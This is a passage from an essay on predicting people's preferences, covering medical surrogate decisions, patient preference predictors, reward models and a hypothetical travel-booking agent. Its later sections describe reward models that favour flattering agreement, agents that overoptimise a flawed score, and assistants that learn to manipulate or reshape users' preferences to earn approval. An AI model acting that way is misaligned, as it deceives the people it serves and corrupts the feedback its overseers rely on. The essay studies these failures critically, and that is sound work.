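- Competent people can demand that others respect their choices. S can no longer make demands.

Even if deciding for oneself is simply valuable, Broström and Johansson argue, a hypothetical decision may not preserve any of this value, because a small change can destroy a value altogether, as when someone sings almost in tune. They also consider a doctor who does what a competent patient would have chosen, but without consulting her. This seems paternalistic, so it looks like the opposite of respecting her autonomy rather than a weaker form of it.

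This example doesn't settle what S's doctors should do. The competent patient may object mainly because the doctor didn't ask her a question that she could have answered, and S couldn't answer such a question.

Broström and Johansson don't conclude that surrogates should abandon substituted judgment. It may be a good rule of thumb for serving a patient's interests, since a surrogate who asks what she would have chosen is less likely to impose his own tastes. Or it may be a way to honour the patient, as when a family picks a hymn the dead person would have liked. On either view, predicting her exact choice matters less than the standard suggests. It may be enough for the surrogate to avoid a decision the patient would never have made.

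Part of the disagreement is about what autonomy is. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty from autonomy as authenticity. Sovereignty means forming and expressing one's own decision, and S can't regain that through any prediction, including a guess by her husband. Authenticity means that what happens to her fits her preferences, so a more accurate prediction is better, whether a person or an AI makes it.

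### How well relatives guess

Researchers test surrogates by describing illnesses to people who are still competent, asking what treatment they would want, and asking their relatives to predict the answers. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which surrogates were wrong about a third of the time. Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best. These findings are compatible if relatives do better on the easier cases, but doctors most need to know what the patient wanted in the unclear ones.

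An obvious weakness of these tests is that what people say they would want in an imagined crisis may differ from what they would want in a real one. Earp and colleagues (2026) explain why it is hard to do better. Doctors can't ask the patient while she is incapacitated, and if she dies, they will never be able to. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before it.

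In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a computer model called the Patient Preference Predictor to help surrogates. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, a large survey would record people's age, religion, education and other characteristics, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would choose. *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin 2018) gives a simplified example in which the patient is an unmarried 34-year-old man with a college degree, and 90% of such men prefer one treatment to another. The model therefore predicts, with 90% confidence, that he would too.

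Earp and colleagues think such a model might well be more accurate than most next of kin. Many people also seem to like the idea. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, mentions a study in which 78.9% of patients wanted doctors to take this kind of data into account when deciding for them. But if S never said she wanted this, doctors who infer from the study that she would have are using group statistics to justify their use of group statistics.

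### Base rates in court and in hospital

Sharadin's 2018 paper starts from a standard legal puzzle. A blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the blue buses in her city, and the Red Bus Company runs the other 1%. A somewhat reliable witness testifies that the bus belonged to the Red Bus Company. In a civil case Jane only has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, and her claim against the Blue Bus Company seems to meet that standard even after allowing for the witness. Yet the overwhelming majority of American courts would not find against the company on this evidence, even if it ran 99.9% of the blue buses. Legal scholars mostly agree that the court needs some evidence about this particular bus, such as a second witness who saw it.

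Sharadin then describes a hospital patient who has written an advance directive refusing extensive palliative care in exactly her present circumstances. Her doctors provide it anyway, because 99.94% of people with her characteristics want it. No supporter of the predictor recommends overriding a directive in this way.

She seems to have a serious complaint, but it is hard to state. She can't say that the doctors made her less likely to get what she wants, because people are sometimes wrong about their own preferences, and we can suppose a percentage high enough that the statistics are more reliable than her directive. She also can't complain merely that they ignored the directive if she wrote it only to get the care she preferred.

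Sharadin considers two explanations. The first is that the hospital violates the patient's autonomy by treating her preference as a product of her age, sex and education, when it comes from her own values. The second is that the statistics are harmless and only sound insulting. Suppose a dinner guest brings wine instead of beer and tells his host, "I know you listen to National Public Radio". She may think he sees her taste in wine as merely a symptom of her taste in radio. If he explains that he wanted to bring something she would like, and had read that the station's listeners tend to prefer wine, she has little reason to complain.

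Sharadin leans towards the second explanation but defends only a conditional conclusion. Anyone who thinks bare statistics are a serious problem in court should worry about them in hospital too, while someone who sees no real problem in court need not worry about either.

The two cases differ in ways that make the first half of this conclusion less secure. A court that finds the evidence too thin can dismiss the claim, but S's doctors must either continue the feeding or stop it. Also, the hospital in the palliative care example both relies on statistics and disregards a decision the patient made. The patient could complain just as much if the hospital had overruled her directive, without using any statistics, because a very perceptive sister said she didn't mean it. Rid and Wendler's predictor is for patients who left no directive.

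Critics have also objected to the predictor on grounds of autonomy. They argue that a good way of deciding for a patient must do more than deliver the treatment she would have chosen, and must use evidence that she would have considered herself. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler, one of whom helped to invent the predictor, conclude that these criticisms give no reason to reject it.

Supporters must still decide which facts to put into the model. Sharadin's 2019 paper discusses Mr T, who is 88, black, dying of cancer and unable to speak, and has no family or friends. One of his doctors has read that black patients tend to prefer more treatment at the end of life, and asks whether Mr T would therefore want a feeding tube and a tracheostomy. Sharadin thinks it is natural to include a patient's religion in such a model, but not a preference for basketball over American football, even if that preference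 strongly predicts treatment choices. Some preferences also rest on false beliefs about one's own worth. If victims of domestic abuse refused pain relief because they thought they deserved to suffer, a model should not pass that preference on to their doctors.

Reasonable people will disagree about which facts to leave out and how to weight the rest, so several reasonable models may make conflicting predictions about the same patient. Sharadin suggests giving each model equal weight. But accuracy alone can't explain why anyone would leave out the basketball if it improves the predictions. A person who still wants it left out must think that a decision about Mr T's life should depend on facts that mattered to him.

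### A model trained on one person

Earp and colleagues proposed their Personalized Patient Preference Predictor partly to meet this demand. Developers would fine-tune an existing language model, meaning train it further, on one patient's own material. This could include her e-mails, blog posts, health records, past treatment decisions and purchases. She could also answer questions about hypothetical illnesses while she was well, or choose between invented treatments in a phone game that forces trade-offs. Developers could give the most relevant material more influence by training the model on it more times.

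The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how sure she would be, how strongly she would feel, and how much she would want her family involved. In S's case, it might find a high chance that she would want to continue the tube feeding, even if most women like her would not.

Nobody had built such a system when Earp and colleagues proposed it. Researchers including Georg Starke and Ralf Jox have since tested a simpler kind of predictor, and published the results in the journal *NEJM AI*. The Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) summarises the study. The researchers used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing, and tried to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained three models:

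- a simple one that used demographic data
- a clinical one that used information likely to be in a health record
- a personalised one that added more detail about the participant's preferences

The researchers tested the models with fivefold cross-validation, fitting each model to four-fifths of the data, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until each fifth had been the test set. The highest mean accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' own partners.

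This is good evidence that a model can match a spouse at guessing this one preference. It also slightly weakens the case against group statistics, since even the demographic model beat people who lived with the participants. But 70.6% is only a little better than the two-thirds that surrogates typically get right. Accuracy on a yes-or-no question also depends on how evenly people divide. If 65% of a group wanted resuscitation, a program that answered "yes" for everybody would be right 65% of the time. The study also doesn't test the proposal by Earp and colleagues, because its personalised model learned from survey answers, not from e-mails or past treatment.

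A related experiment suggests that a language model may not be the best tool for learning from a person's past decisions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of how one person had chosen between patients who needed a kidney, then asked them to predict that person's other choices. The examples produced little or no systematic improvement. They did contain enough information, because a small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples correctly predicted about 82% of choices when people had to pick a patient, and 76% when they could also decline to decide. The experiment put the examples in the prompt rather than fine-tuning the models on them, and the choices concerned other people's treatment, so fine-tuning on a patient's own medical history could work better.

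### What a personal model adds to the record

Sharadin (2024), in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, objects that developers train language models to predict the next piece of a text, not a patient's medical choices. Sharadin adds that small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, so doctors would need to know which wording produces the prediction they should trust. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, worry that a fine-tuned model could revert to the most common view in its original training data, even if the patient held the opposite view.

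In reply, Earp and colleagues treat these as engineering problems. Developers can test many wordings and combine the answers, and can adjust how far fine-tuning overrides the original training. They think experiments will settle whether this works. They also point to the *NEJM AI* study, which two of their critics helped to produce, and to simulations of 1,052 people based on two-hour interviews. The simulations reached about 85% on a general social survey.

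That figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, a simulation that scored 85% on this measure would match about 68% of their original answers. Earp and colleagues rightly suggest that 85% accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the survey result doesn't show that a model is close to that accuracy.

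A different objection would remain even if the model were accurate. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a model is meant both to predict the patient's choice correctly and to base the prediction on evidence of her own values. Suppose Alice is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash. If she wrote to a close friend last month that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and attached to a machine, her family can read the message and don't need a model to restate it. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer, probably from patterns in other people's writing. Her family may mistake that answer for Alice's own view because the model learned from her e-mails, especially if it writes in her style.

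Mixed evidence is another problem. Perhaps Alice belonged for years to a church that forbids withdrawing life support, and often repeated its teaching. Recently she confided to a friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she hid her doubts from her family. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to favour the old view because it appears more often in her messages.

Marchegiani would instead build a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever. It would find Alice's own statements for and against life support and show each with its date, context and a link to the original. The family and doctors would interpret them. The tool would expose more of Alice's private life, and that of everyone who wrote to her, than a model that gives a single answer. It could also leave the family undecided, though Marchegiani thinks they ought to see any conflict in the evidence.

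The dilemma is strongest when Alice either discussed life support clearly or left nothing relevant. Many people will have left something in between, such as a hundred remarks about independence, pain and family, none of which settles whether they would want life support. A search tool could find these remarks, but someone would still have to combine them into a judgement, and a model might do this better than exhausted relatives. Marchegiani accepts that how accurate a model would be without direct evidence is an open empirical question, but thinks it would probably need to be significantly more accurate than the search tool to make up for being harder to check.

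### Personal data and the patient's reasons

Using a patient's own data doesn't ensure that a model reflects her reasons, though Earp and colleagues argued in 2024 that a personalised model would reflect a patient's reasons and values more directly than a demographic one. Marchegiani imagines a model that uses a patient's habits of ordering Chinese food and watching horror films to predict that she would refuse life support, since people with those habits tend to refuse it. These data are personal, but they have nothing to do with why she would refuse. Demographic data can sometimes include a patient's reasons. Her religion, for example, is a demographic fact she shares with millions of people, and it may be exactly why she would refuse.

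Earp and colleagues now doubt that a surrogate has to understand the patient's reasons. If Grandpa wants doctors to stop treatment when he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, knowing this is useful even if nobody knows why he wants it. Respecting his wish doesn't require an explanation, just as Bob didn't have to explain his refusal.

The example works because Grandpa has specified the circumstances. Suppose instead that he has a 30% chance of full recovery, but if he doesn't recover he will live for years in pain. The pain will probably change his decision if he set his limit because he dreaded suffering, but it may not if he set it because he dreaded losing his mind. To predict his choice, his family needs to know why he set the limit, just as Ana's agent needed to know why she took trains.

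Earp and colleagues also suggest that a model could support its prediction by citing evidence, such as an e-mail from 1990 in which a patient called John wrote that he would never want to live unable to communicate. His family could then judge how much that e-mail should count. This would help if the e-mail exists, but Marchegiani points out that nobody can currently trace a fine-tuned model's answer reliably to a particular text in its training data. The e-mail might support the prediction without having produced it, and a search tool could show the family the original.

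Even correctly inferring a patient's reason may not be enough to respect her autonomy. Marchegiani reports a dispute between Earp and colleagues and the philosopher Marco Annoni, who holds that respecting autonomy requires following preferences the patient expressed through a specific act of self-determination. Writing an advance directive is such an act, but making a passing remark in an e-mail usually isn't. Marchegiani replies that people sometimes make real decisions in private messages, as when someone discusses organ donation with a friend at length and concludes that she wants to be a donor. If Annoni is right, the family should look for moments when Alice made up her mind, and give less weight to signs of what she was inclined to want.

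### When the person can still answer

Ana's agent can show her the old bookings and messages behind a prediction, as Marchegiani's tool would. It also has to solve Sharadin's problem of which facts to use, since Ana may be happy for it to learn from her train tickets but not from her medical records or from what her neighbours buy.

Ana's agent can't use the main excuse for acting on a prediction of a patient's choice, which is that nobody can ask the patient. A medical predictor is useful if it improves on a relative's guess, because doctors would otherwise have only that guess. The agent's prediction has to be judged against Ana's own answer, which it can usually get by interrupting her. An accuracy of 70.6% may help S's family, but an agent with that accuracy would buy the wrong thing about three times in ten. Even if the agent guesses correctly, Ana can make the same complaint as Broström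 and Johansson's competent patient if it could easily have asked her.

Ana can also correct the agent. If it books the wrong train, she can complain, cancel the ticket and change its instructions, and the agent can learn from all three. Doctors who stop S's feeding will never find out whether they guessed right. Ana can also withdraw her permission at any time, while S could only have refused in advance. But being able to correct the agent or withdraw permission helps Ana little if she can't undo the mistake.

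Because Ana can interact with her agent, she also faces a risk that S no longer faces. Sharadin warns in the 2024 paper that if developers reward a system only for accurate predictions, it can improve its score by making people's preferences easier to predict. No prediction can now change what S wanted before her heart stopped, but Ana sees her agent's suggestions every week, and they could change what she wants.

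Some proposals would use medical predictors while patients can still answer. In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues welcome Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive for a person to edit and approve while she is well. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient co-pilot" in development that learns what matters to someone by taking her through different scenarios. If such a model predicts wrongly, it hasn't decided anything for her, because its prediction is only a proposal until she accepts it. Ana's agent could similarly draft a rule from her past bookings, such as "take the train if the journey is under six hours and the ticket is refundable", and ask her to change or approve it. If she approves it after reading it properly, the agent has her decision to follow as well as a prediction.

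The medical case is closest to Ana's when she can't be reached for a short time. Suppose she is asleep on a long flight, her connection has just been cancelled, and one seat is left on the next train. Her agent can't ask her before the seat sells, so it has to guess what she would want, much as S's family does. But Ana will wake up in a few hours, and she could have told the agent before take-off how much it may spend without asking her.

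## Where learned preference models stop representing the person

To rebook Ana while she sleeps, her agent would probably use a preference model, also called a reward model, which gives higher scores to the options people prefer. Developers collect comparisons in which somebody chose one of two options, and fit the model to predict those choices. The model can then score any option, including ones that nobody has compared. Developers either train the agent to produce options that score highly, or have it generate many options and keep the one with the top score.

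### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options. If options A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that someone picks A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For each comparison, the loss is

−ln P(chosen option over rejected option)

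The loss is 0.05 if the model gave the actual choice a probability of 95%, and 3.0 if it gave it only 5%.

Suppose 100 people compare A with B, and 60 of them choose A. If A's score were 2 higher than B's, the loss would be 0.13 for each of those 60 people and 2.13 for each of the other 40, an average of 0.93. The average is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives A a 60% chance of being chosen, which happens when A's score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than B's.

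### Whose preferences the scores combine

Ana may be one of the 40 people who chose B. Even if she would choose B every time, the model scores A higher, so an agent that relies on it will book A for her. The model fits people's real choices as well as it can, but its ranking doesn't match Ana's preference.

The lead of 0.41 doesn't show how the group divides. Everyone in it might pick A 60% of the time, or 60 people might always pick A while 40 always pick B. In the second case, the model's 60% is accurate for the group as a whole, but no individual picks A 60% of the time.

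*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who is choosing. A model trained only on Ana's bookings can have hidden context too, if she travels differently for work and for pleasure and the record doesn't show which trips were for work.

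"Distributional Preference Learning" proves that when feedback depends on context the model can't see, such as who gave it, a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is an option's average chance of beating the others. This rule ignores how much is at stake in each comparison. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, using feedback from customers who mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves the majority a little reading but may leave poorer students unable to afford college.

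Siththaranjan and his co-authors proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking of options by average utility from anonymous comparisons, but their proof covered people who always pick the option they value more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to people whose choices are noisy, even though how reliably people choose may reflect how strong their preferences are. Its Proposition 5.1 covers any case with at least two options and two types of people, provided that the chance of choosing an option varies continuously with how much more utility it has than the alternative. In these cases, no method can learn the ranking without information about who made which comparison, however much data it has.

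Two invented groups show why:

| Group | Share of choices for A | Average lead in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 60% | 0.41 for A |
| Three-quarters pick A 80% of the time, and the rest pick B 99.9% of the time | 60% | 0.69 for B |

Both groups produce the same anonymous data, yet A is better on average for one group and B for the other. Shirali and colleagues show that developers can partly correct for such differences if they know which pairs of answers came from the same person, because they can use those pairs to learn how much people disagree.

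Another odd property of the Borda count is that an option's rank depends on what developers compared it with. Using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, Shirali and colleagues estimated how different groups valued the possible answers, then varied how often each answer appeared in comparisons. This changed the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. The answer that the Borda count ranked first was only the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else.

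Average utility is the wrong target for an agent that acts for one person, who has no reason to accept a booking just because the average traveller would like it. It may be sensible for a chatbot that has to give everyone the same answer.

### Models of one person

Ana will never make enough comparisons to train a separate model for her from scratch. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) represents each person's scores as a weighted sum of a few shared scoring functions. If those functions happened to measure comfort, speed and price, the method would only need to learn three weights for Ana. It also uses other people's data to find starting weights that a handful of new comparisons can adjust.

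This greatly reduces how much Ana has to tell the agent. But until her own comparisons change a weight, that weight still comes from other people. And if none of the shared functions measures emissions, her model can't account for them, whatever the weights.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that trained reward models' scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised answers, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The models were small, but stronger language models acting as judges did about equally well. The human raters agreed only moderately with one another and were judging answers written for somebody else, so the low correlation may partly come from their guesses about what that person would like.

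*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses a more suitable test. Each item pairs a response that follows one user's criteria with one that breaks them. Scores on this benchmark predicted better than scores on older benchmarks how well a preference model worked when developers used it to select responses or to train the model that writes them. An agent's developer could build a similar test from Ana's criteria, though it would be only as good as her account of them.

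### Scores that follow the wrong feature

Even if every comparison came from Ana, the model could fit them by tracking something she doesn't care about, just as a wish to have a desk, cut emissions or avoid flying could explain her old train journeys. Written answers have many more features a model could track in this way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks among the things that can raise an answer's score whether or not the answer is helpful.

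Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured several of these effects in five reward models, including some of the best available (*One Bias After Another*, 2026). They mostly used questions with known answers, so they could tell when a model scored a wrong answer above a correct one.

- **Agreement:** They kept only questions that the model got right on its own, then added a user's wrong suggestion. The models gave the suggested answer the top score between 24% and 63% of the time.
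- **Hedging:** They put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers. Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average, because the models often scored a confident wrong answer higher.
- **Length:** An older model did no better than chance when right and wrong answers to maths problems were about equally long, but usually picked the right answer once the researchers had padded it to nearly three times the length. Several newer models had the opposite fault and marked long answers down, apparently because their developers had tried too hard to remove the old bias.
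- **Style:** The scores also varied slightly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models.

A bias towards agreeing with the user is especially problematic in an agent. If Ana wrongly believes the coach is quickest and writes "the coach is quickest, isn't it?", a model with this bias may give the highest score to an itinerary that agrees with her. One of the five models favoured users' correct suggestions 99.6% of the time and their wrong ones 58% of the time, so a developer who tested it only with correct suggestions would have thought it nearly perfect.

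Fein and colleagues reduced the effects of length and hedging by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to each feature and subtracting it. Average accuracy on a general benchmark barely changed, going from 70.1% to 69.3% for the length correction. The same method failed for agreement because making the models agree less with wrong suggestions also removed some of their agreement with right ones. Such errors would be much harder to find in a model of Ana's travel preferences, because there are no correct answers to check it against.

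Removing one bias can also create another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model against a reward model while subtracting points for length. As they increased the penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty had barely changed either figure. A plausible explanation is that the penalty discouraged hedging, which adds words and which reward models tend to score low anyway.

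Developers would not have caught this by testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction that works and one that moves the problem elsewhere can give identical results on every such test, even if the testers know the true value of each answer. To tell the two apart, developers have to train a system on the corrected scores, or use those scores to select answers, and then measure what else has changed. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had worked.

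### Searching for the highest score

Suppose a model predicts Ana's choices well on ordinary trips and overrates itineraries as often as it underrates them. Those errors mostly cancel out if the agent scores a few typical itineraries. But the agent books the itinerary with the highest score, which can get that score because Ana would love it or because the model overrates it. As the agent searches more itineraries, it can find ones that the model overrates more severely.

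Suppose the true values of ordinary itineraries vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors vary independently by the same amount. On average, half of the top-scoring itinerary's score is then error, but it is still a good trip. Suppose also that in one itinerary in a thousand, the model mistakes a night on a station bench for a night in a hotel. It scores that itinerary above everything else, although its true value to Ana is −3.

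| Itineraries searched | True value of the best-scoring ordinary one | Chance of booking a misread one | Average true value of the booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | −1.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | Almost 100% | −3.0 |

Searching a hundred itineraries is better than searching ten, but searching a thousand is worse than choosing at random. The model is equally accurate in every row. A developer who tested it on typical pairs of itineraries would hardly ever see the ones it gets wrong, but when the search is long, Ana's result depends on them.

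In 2023, Gao and colleagues found this rise and fall in language models. They used a fixed reward model in place of human judges so they could compare its "true" reward with the score of a second model that imitated it. The true reward first grew with the square root of the distance training had moved the system from its starting point, then fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their theory, the average gain in true reward is at most

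σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

σ is how much the true values of options vary, and M is the number of comparisons. K is how far the system has moved from its original behaviour, and p is the share of all options that are relevant to a given request. If p is 1%, the gain is at most 2.5σ with a thousand comparisons and 4.5σ with a million, so a thousand times as much data less than doubles the limit.

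They recommend letting K grow in line with ln(pM) to avoid both wasted data and overoptimisation. Picking the best of n options uses roughly ln n of the budget K, so the agent should search about as many options as it has relevant comparisons. In their experiments, smaller models learned from up to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a large reward model. The results closely matched the predicted growth with the amount of data. But these experiments, like Gao's, tested how well one model can imitate another, and people may be harder to imitate.

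The formula is discouraging for Ana's agent, which may have a few dozen of her choices to learn from and thousands of itineraries to search. The theory also assumes that knowing the value of one option doesn't help predict the value of another, so if none of her old trips is on sale again, p and the possible gain are both effectively zero. A real model can do better by using features that old and new trips share, but only if Ana cares about those features.

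Accuracy on past choices is also a poor guide to which model is safe to optimise. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models that write out their reasoning before judging a text with ones that give only a verdict. The reasoning models did better on fixed tests but usually did worse when researchers used them to train a writing model. Some partly trained reward models also produced better writing models than their finished versions did. So even if an agent predicts 90% of Ana's past choices, she might not accept 90% of the trips it finds by searching for the highest score.

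### When the agent changes what the person wants

So far we have assumed that Ana's preferences stay the same while the agent learns them. If her agent affects what she wants, it can also improve its score by changing her preferences, as Sharadin warned.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. Her developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than reminding her to eat well, so it soothes them. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. The assistant's training rewarded whatever led to high ratings, and changing the person who gave the ratings was one way to get them, even though nobody designed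 the assistant to manipulate her.

In a simpler example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he values this at −100 each time. Once he has seen one he becomes a believer, and as long as the system keeps showing them, he values each at +100. If the system does nothing, its score is 0. Over three rounds, the value of showing him the theories every time depends on which Bob does the judging:

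| Who judges | Total value |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 |
| Bob as he is in each round | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 |

A recommender system that adds up clicks as they happen is close to the middle row. The usual way of training chatbots is closer to the bottom row, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

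Carroll and colleagues show that even the top row, which relies on a person's original preferences, has problems. If Bob had started out as a believer, the system would work to keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to have doubts. Collecting new data wouldn't help much, because his answers would reflect the beliefs the system had maintained. A system that serves someone's original preferences can even change them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. With an assistant's encouragement he becomes one, and finds that he hates it.

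Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. Converting Bob benefits the system only from the third round, so a system that looked two rounds ahead would gain nothing by it. But clickbait benefits the system immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans less far ahead is more likely to use it.

### Why later approval isn't enough

Alice's assistant may have done something wrong even if she ends up happy with what it did, though people do often come to value things they once resisted, such as an instrument their parents made them practise.

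The assistant produced the approval that is supposed to justify its actions. Bob approves of the conspiracy theories because he has seen them. If the assistant had turned him into a devoted sceptic instead, he would presumably have approved of that. When someone would approve of a change whichever way it went, his approval is no evidence that it was for the better. Bob's approval also comes too late to be permission, since he had no chance to refuse while he still wanted to.

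Later approval still carries some weight, and it carries more if the person understands how she changed, could have resisted, and knows what she gave up. Franklin and colleagues suggest asking people about their preference-change preferences, meaning their views on how their preferences should form. They cite an argument that subliminal influence is wrong because, unlike learning or deliberately working on one's character, it leaves someone with preferences whose origin she can't understand. Ana might be glad if she came to like night trains because her agent explained how they work, but furious if she learned that it had been hiding the flights.

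Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit a different story about Bob in which the influence seems good, so the scores can't show whether an influence was legitimate. The researchers compare eight possible objectives for an AI system whose user's preferences may change, and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious one allows the system to act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing, which in Bob's case means it never acts.

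*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) accepts that AI systems will influence people and proposes limits on how they do it. It cites research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference had been weak or uncertain. An agent that fills in Ana's vaguest preferences may therefore influence her most where it knows least about her.

Their system would try to improve a person's well-being within five constraints:

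- It must not create lasting conflict between her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- She must, at the end, endorse how things went.
- It must not shift her preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed otherwise.
- It must not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

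Later approval is only one of the five constraints, and the others would rule out much of what happened to Bob. But Kanwal and Tran have not tested their mathematical sketch, and somebody still has to decide how much influence is too much and what would have happened without the system's influence. A limit on how fast preferences change could permit slow manipulation while blocking a sudden but sensible change of mind, such as Ana's when she learns how much carbon her flights emit. None of the constraints requires the system to tell her that it is influencing her or to ask whether she minds.

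### Giving the model a measure of doubt

One remedy is to have the model produce a range of scores for each option. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to do this on a dataset that mixed two kinds of comparison without labeling them. Some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The ranges were wider on the mixed data than on either kind alone, which indicated that the mixed data lacked information about how raters had chosen.

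The researchers then used the ranges to make the models cautious. They collected prompts meant to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully, and checked how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary model trained on the mixed data did so 25% of the time. One of the new models did so 32% of the time when the researchers used its average scores, but only 13% when they judged each response by nearly the lowest score in its range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The ranges therefore helped only once the researchers had decided to avoid responses that might be very bad.

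This kind of caution could also fail Ana if some travellers love overnight coaches and others hate them. A cautious agent will avoid the coaches even if she loves them, because the range reflects disagreement in the data and doesn't show which side she is on. The range also doesn't measure errors from having too little data, which are a main danger in a long search. Developers can look for these errors by training several models and distrusting options on which the models disagree, but models that learned from the same comparisons may all make the same mistake.

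### Asking before acting

A wide range of scores is a good reason to ask Ana. Suppose a wrong booking would do her 20 units of harm and an interruption would do 2. If the agent is 60% sure that she wants the train, booking it without asking does 8 units of harm on average, so it should ask. If it is 95% sure, the average harm is only 1 unit, so it can book without asking.

Ana's answer solves the pooling problem for that trip because it comes from her. If the agent shows her the full itinerary, she can also spot the night on the station bench. But the calculation depends on the agent's confidence, which is least reliable after a long search or when the model has learned mostly from other people. An agent that asks only when its confidence is low will skip some of the questions that matter most. The calculation also covers only mistakes about what Ana wants, and some decisions are hers to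 make even if the agent is sure.

When she can't answer, the agent can follow Kanwal and Tran's last constraint and keep her options open, for instance by reserving a seat she can cancel in the morning.

Asking Ana also gives the agent a chance to influence her. Kanwal and Tran note that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive it than when told how many die, though the odds are the same. If developers reward the agent whenever Ana says yes, it may learn to describe its suggestion attractively and leave out the drawbacks. Developers can reduce this risk by not training the agent on her approval rate, and by having it show the strongest alternative alongside its suggestion.

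### Recording reasons with each comparison

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes that preference labels "indicate which response is preferred but not why". It proposes a reward model that scores an answer on a written list of behaviours and combines the scores using weights that developers can read. For Ana, the list might include having a desk, avoiding flights, low emissions and price. If the model gave a large weight to whether the agent had recommended the trip, she or a developer could see that weight and remove it.

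In one test, a language model compared responses using the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which discourages flattering users. A reward model fitted to those comparisons still gave flattery a positive weight. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could fit another version in which bad behaviours could never raise a score, and penalising flattery made the model less sensitive to users' stated opinions. Restricting a reward model to a list of features can also keep out biases that depend on information outside the list, but the model will miss Ana's fear of flying if the list omits it.

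*P-GenRM* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to choose the better of two responses for a user and explain that user's preference. This explanation may help developers find mistakes, but it is the model's guess about the user's reasons. The writing experiments also suggest that a reward model's written reasoning does not protect against overoptimisation.

The reasons Ana gives are better evidence, though the experiments with stockings and photographs show that people can sincerely give a wrong explanation. Her agent could ask for a short reason when she makes an important choice, and later check whether that reason predicts what she does when one option has a desk and another has lower emissions. It should ask before it shows her its recommendation. Otherwise she may repeat the agent's reason for taking the train, and the agent will record it as hers.

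## Experiments with language models acting on people's preferences

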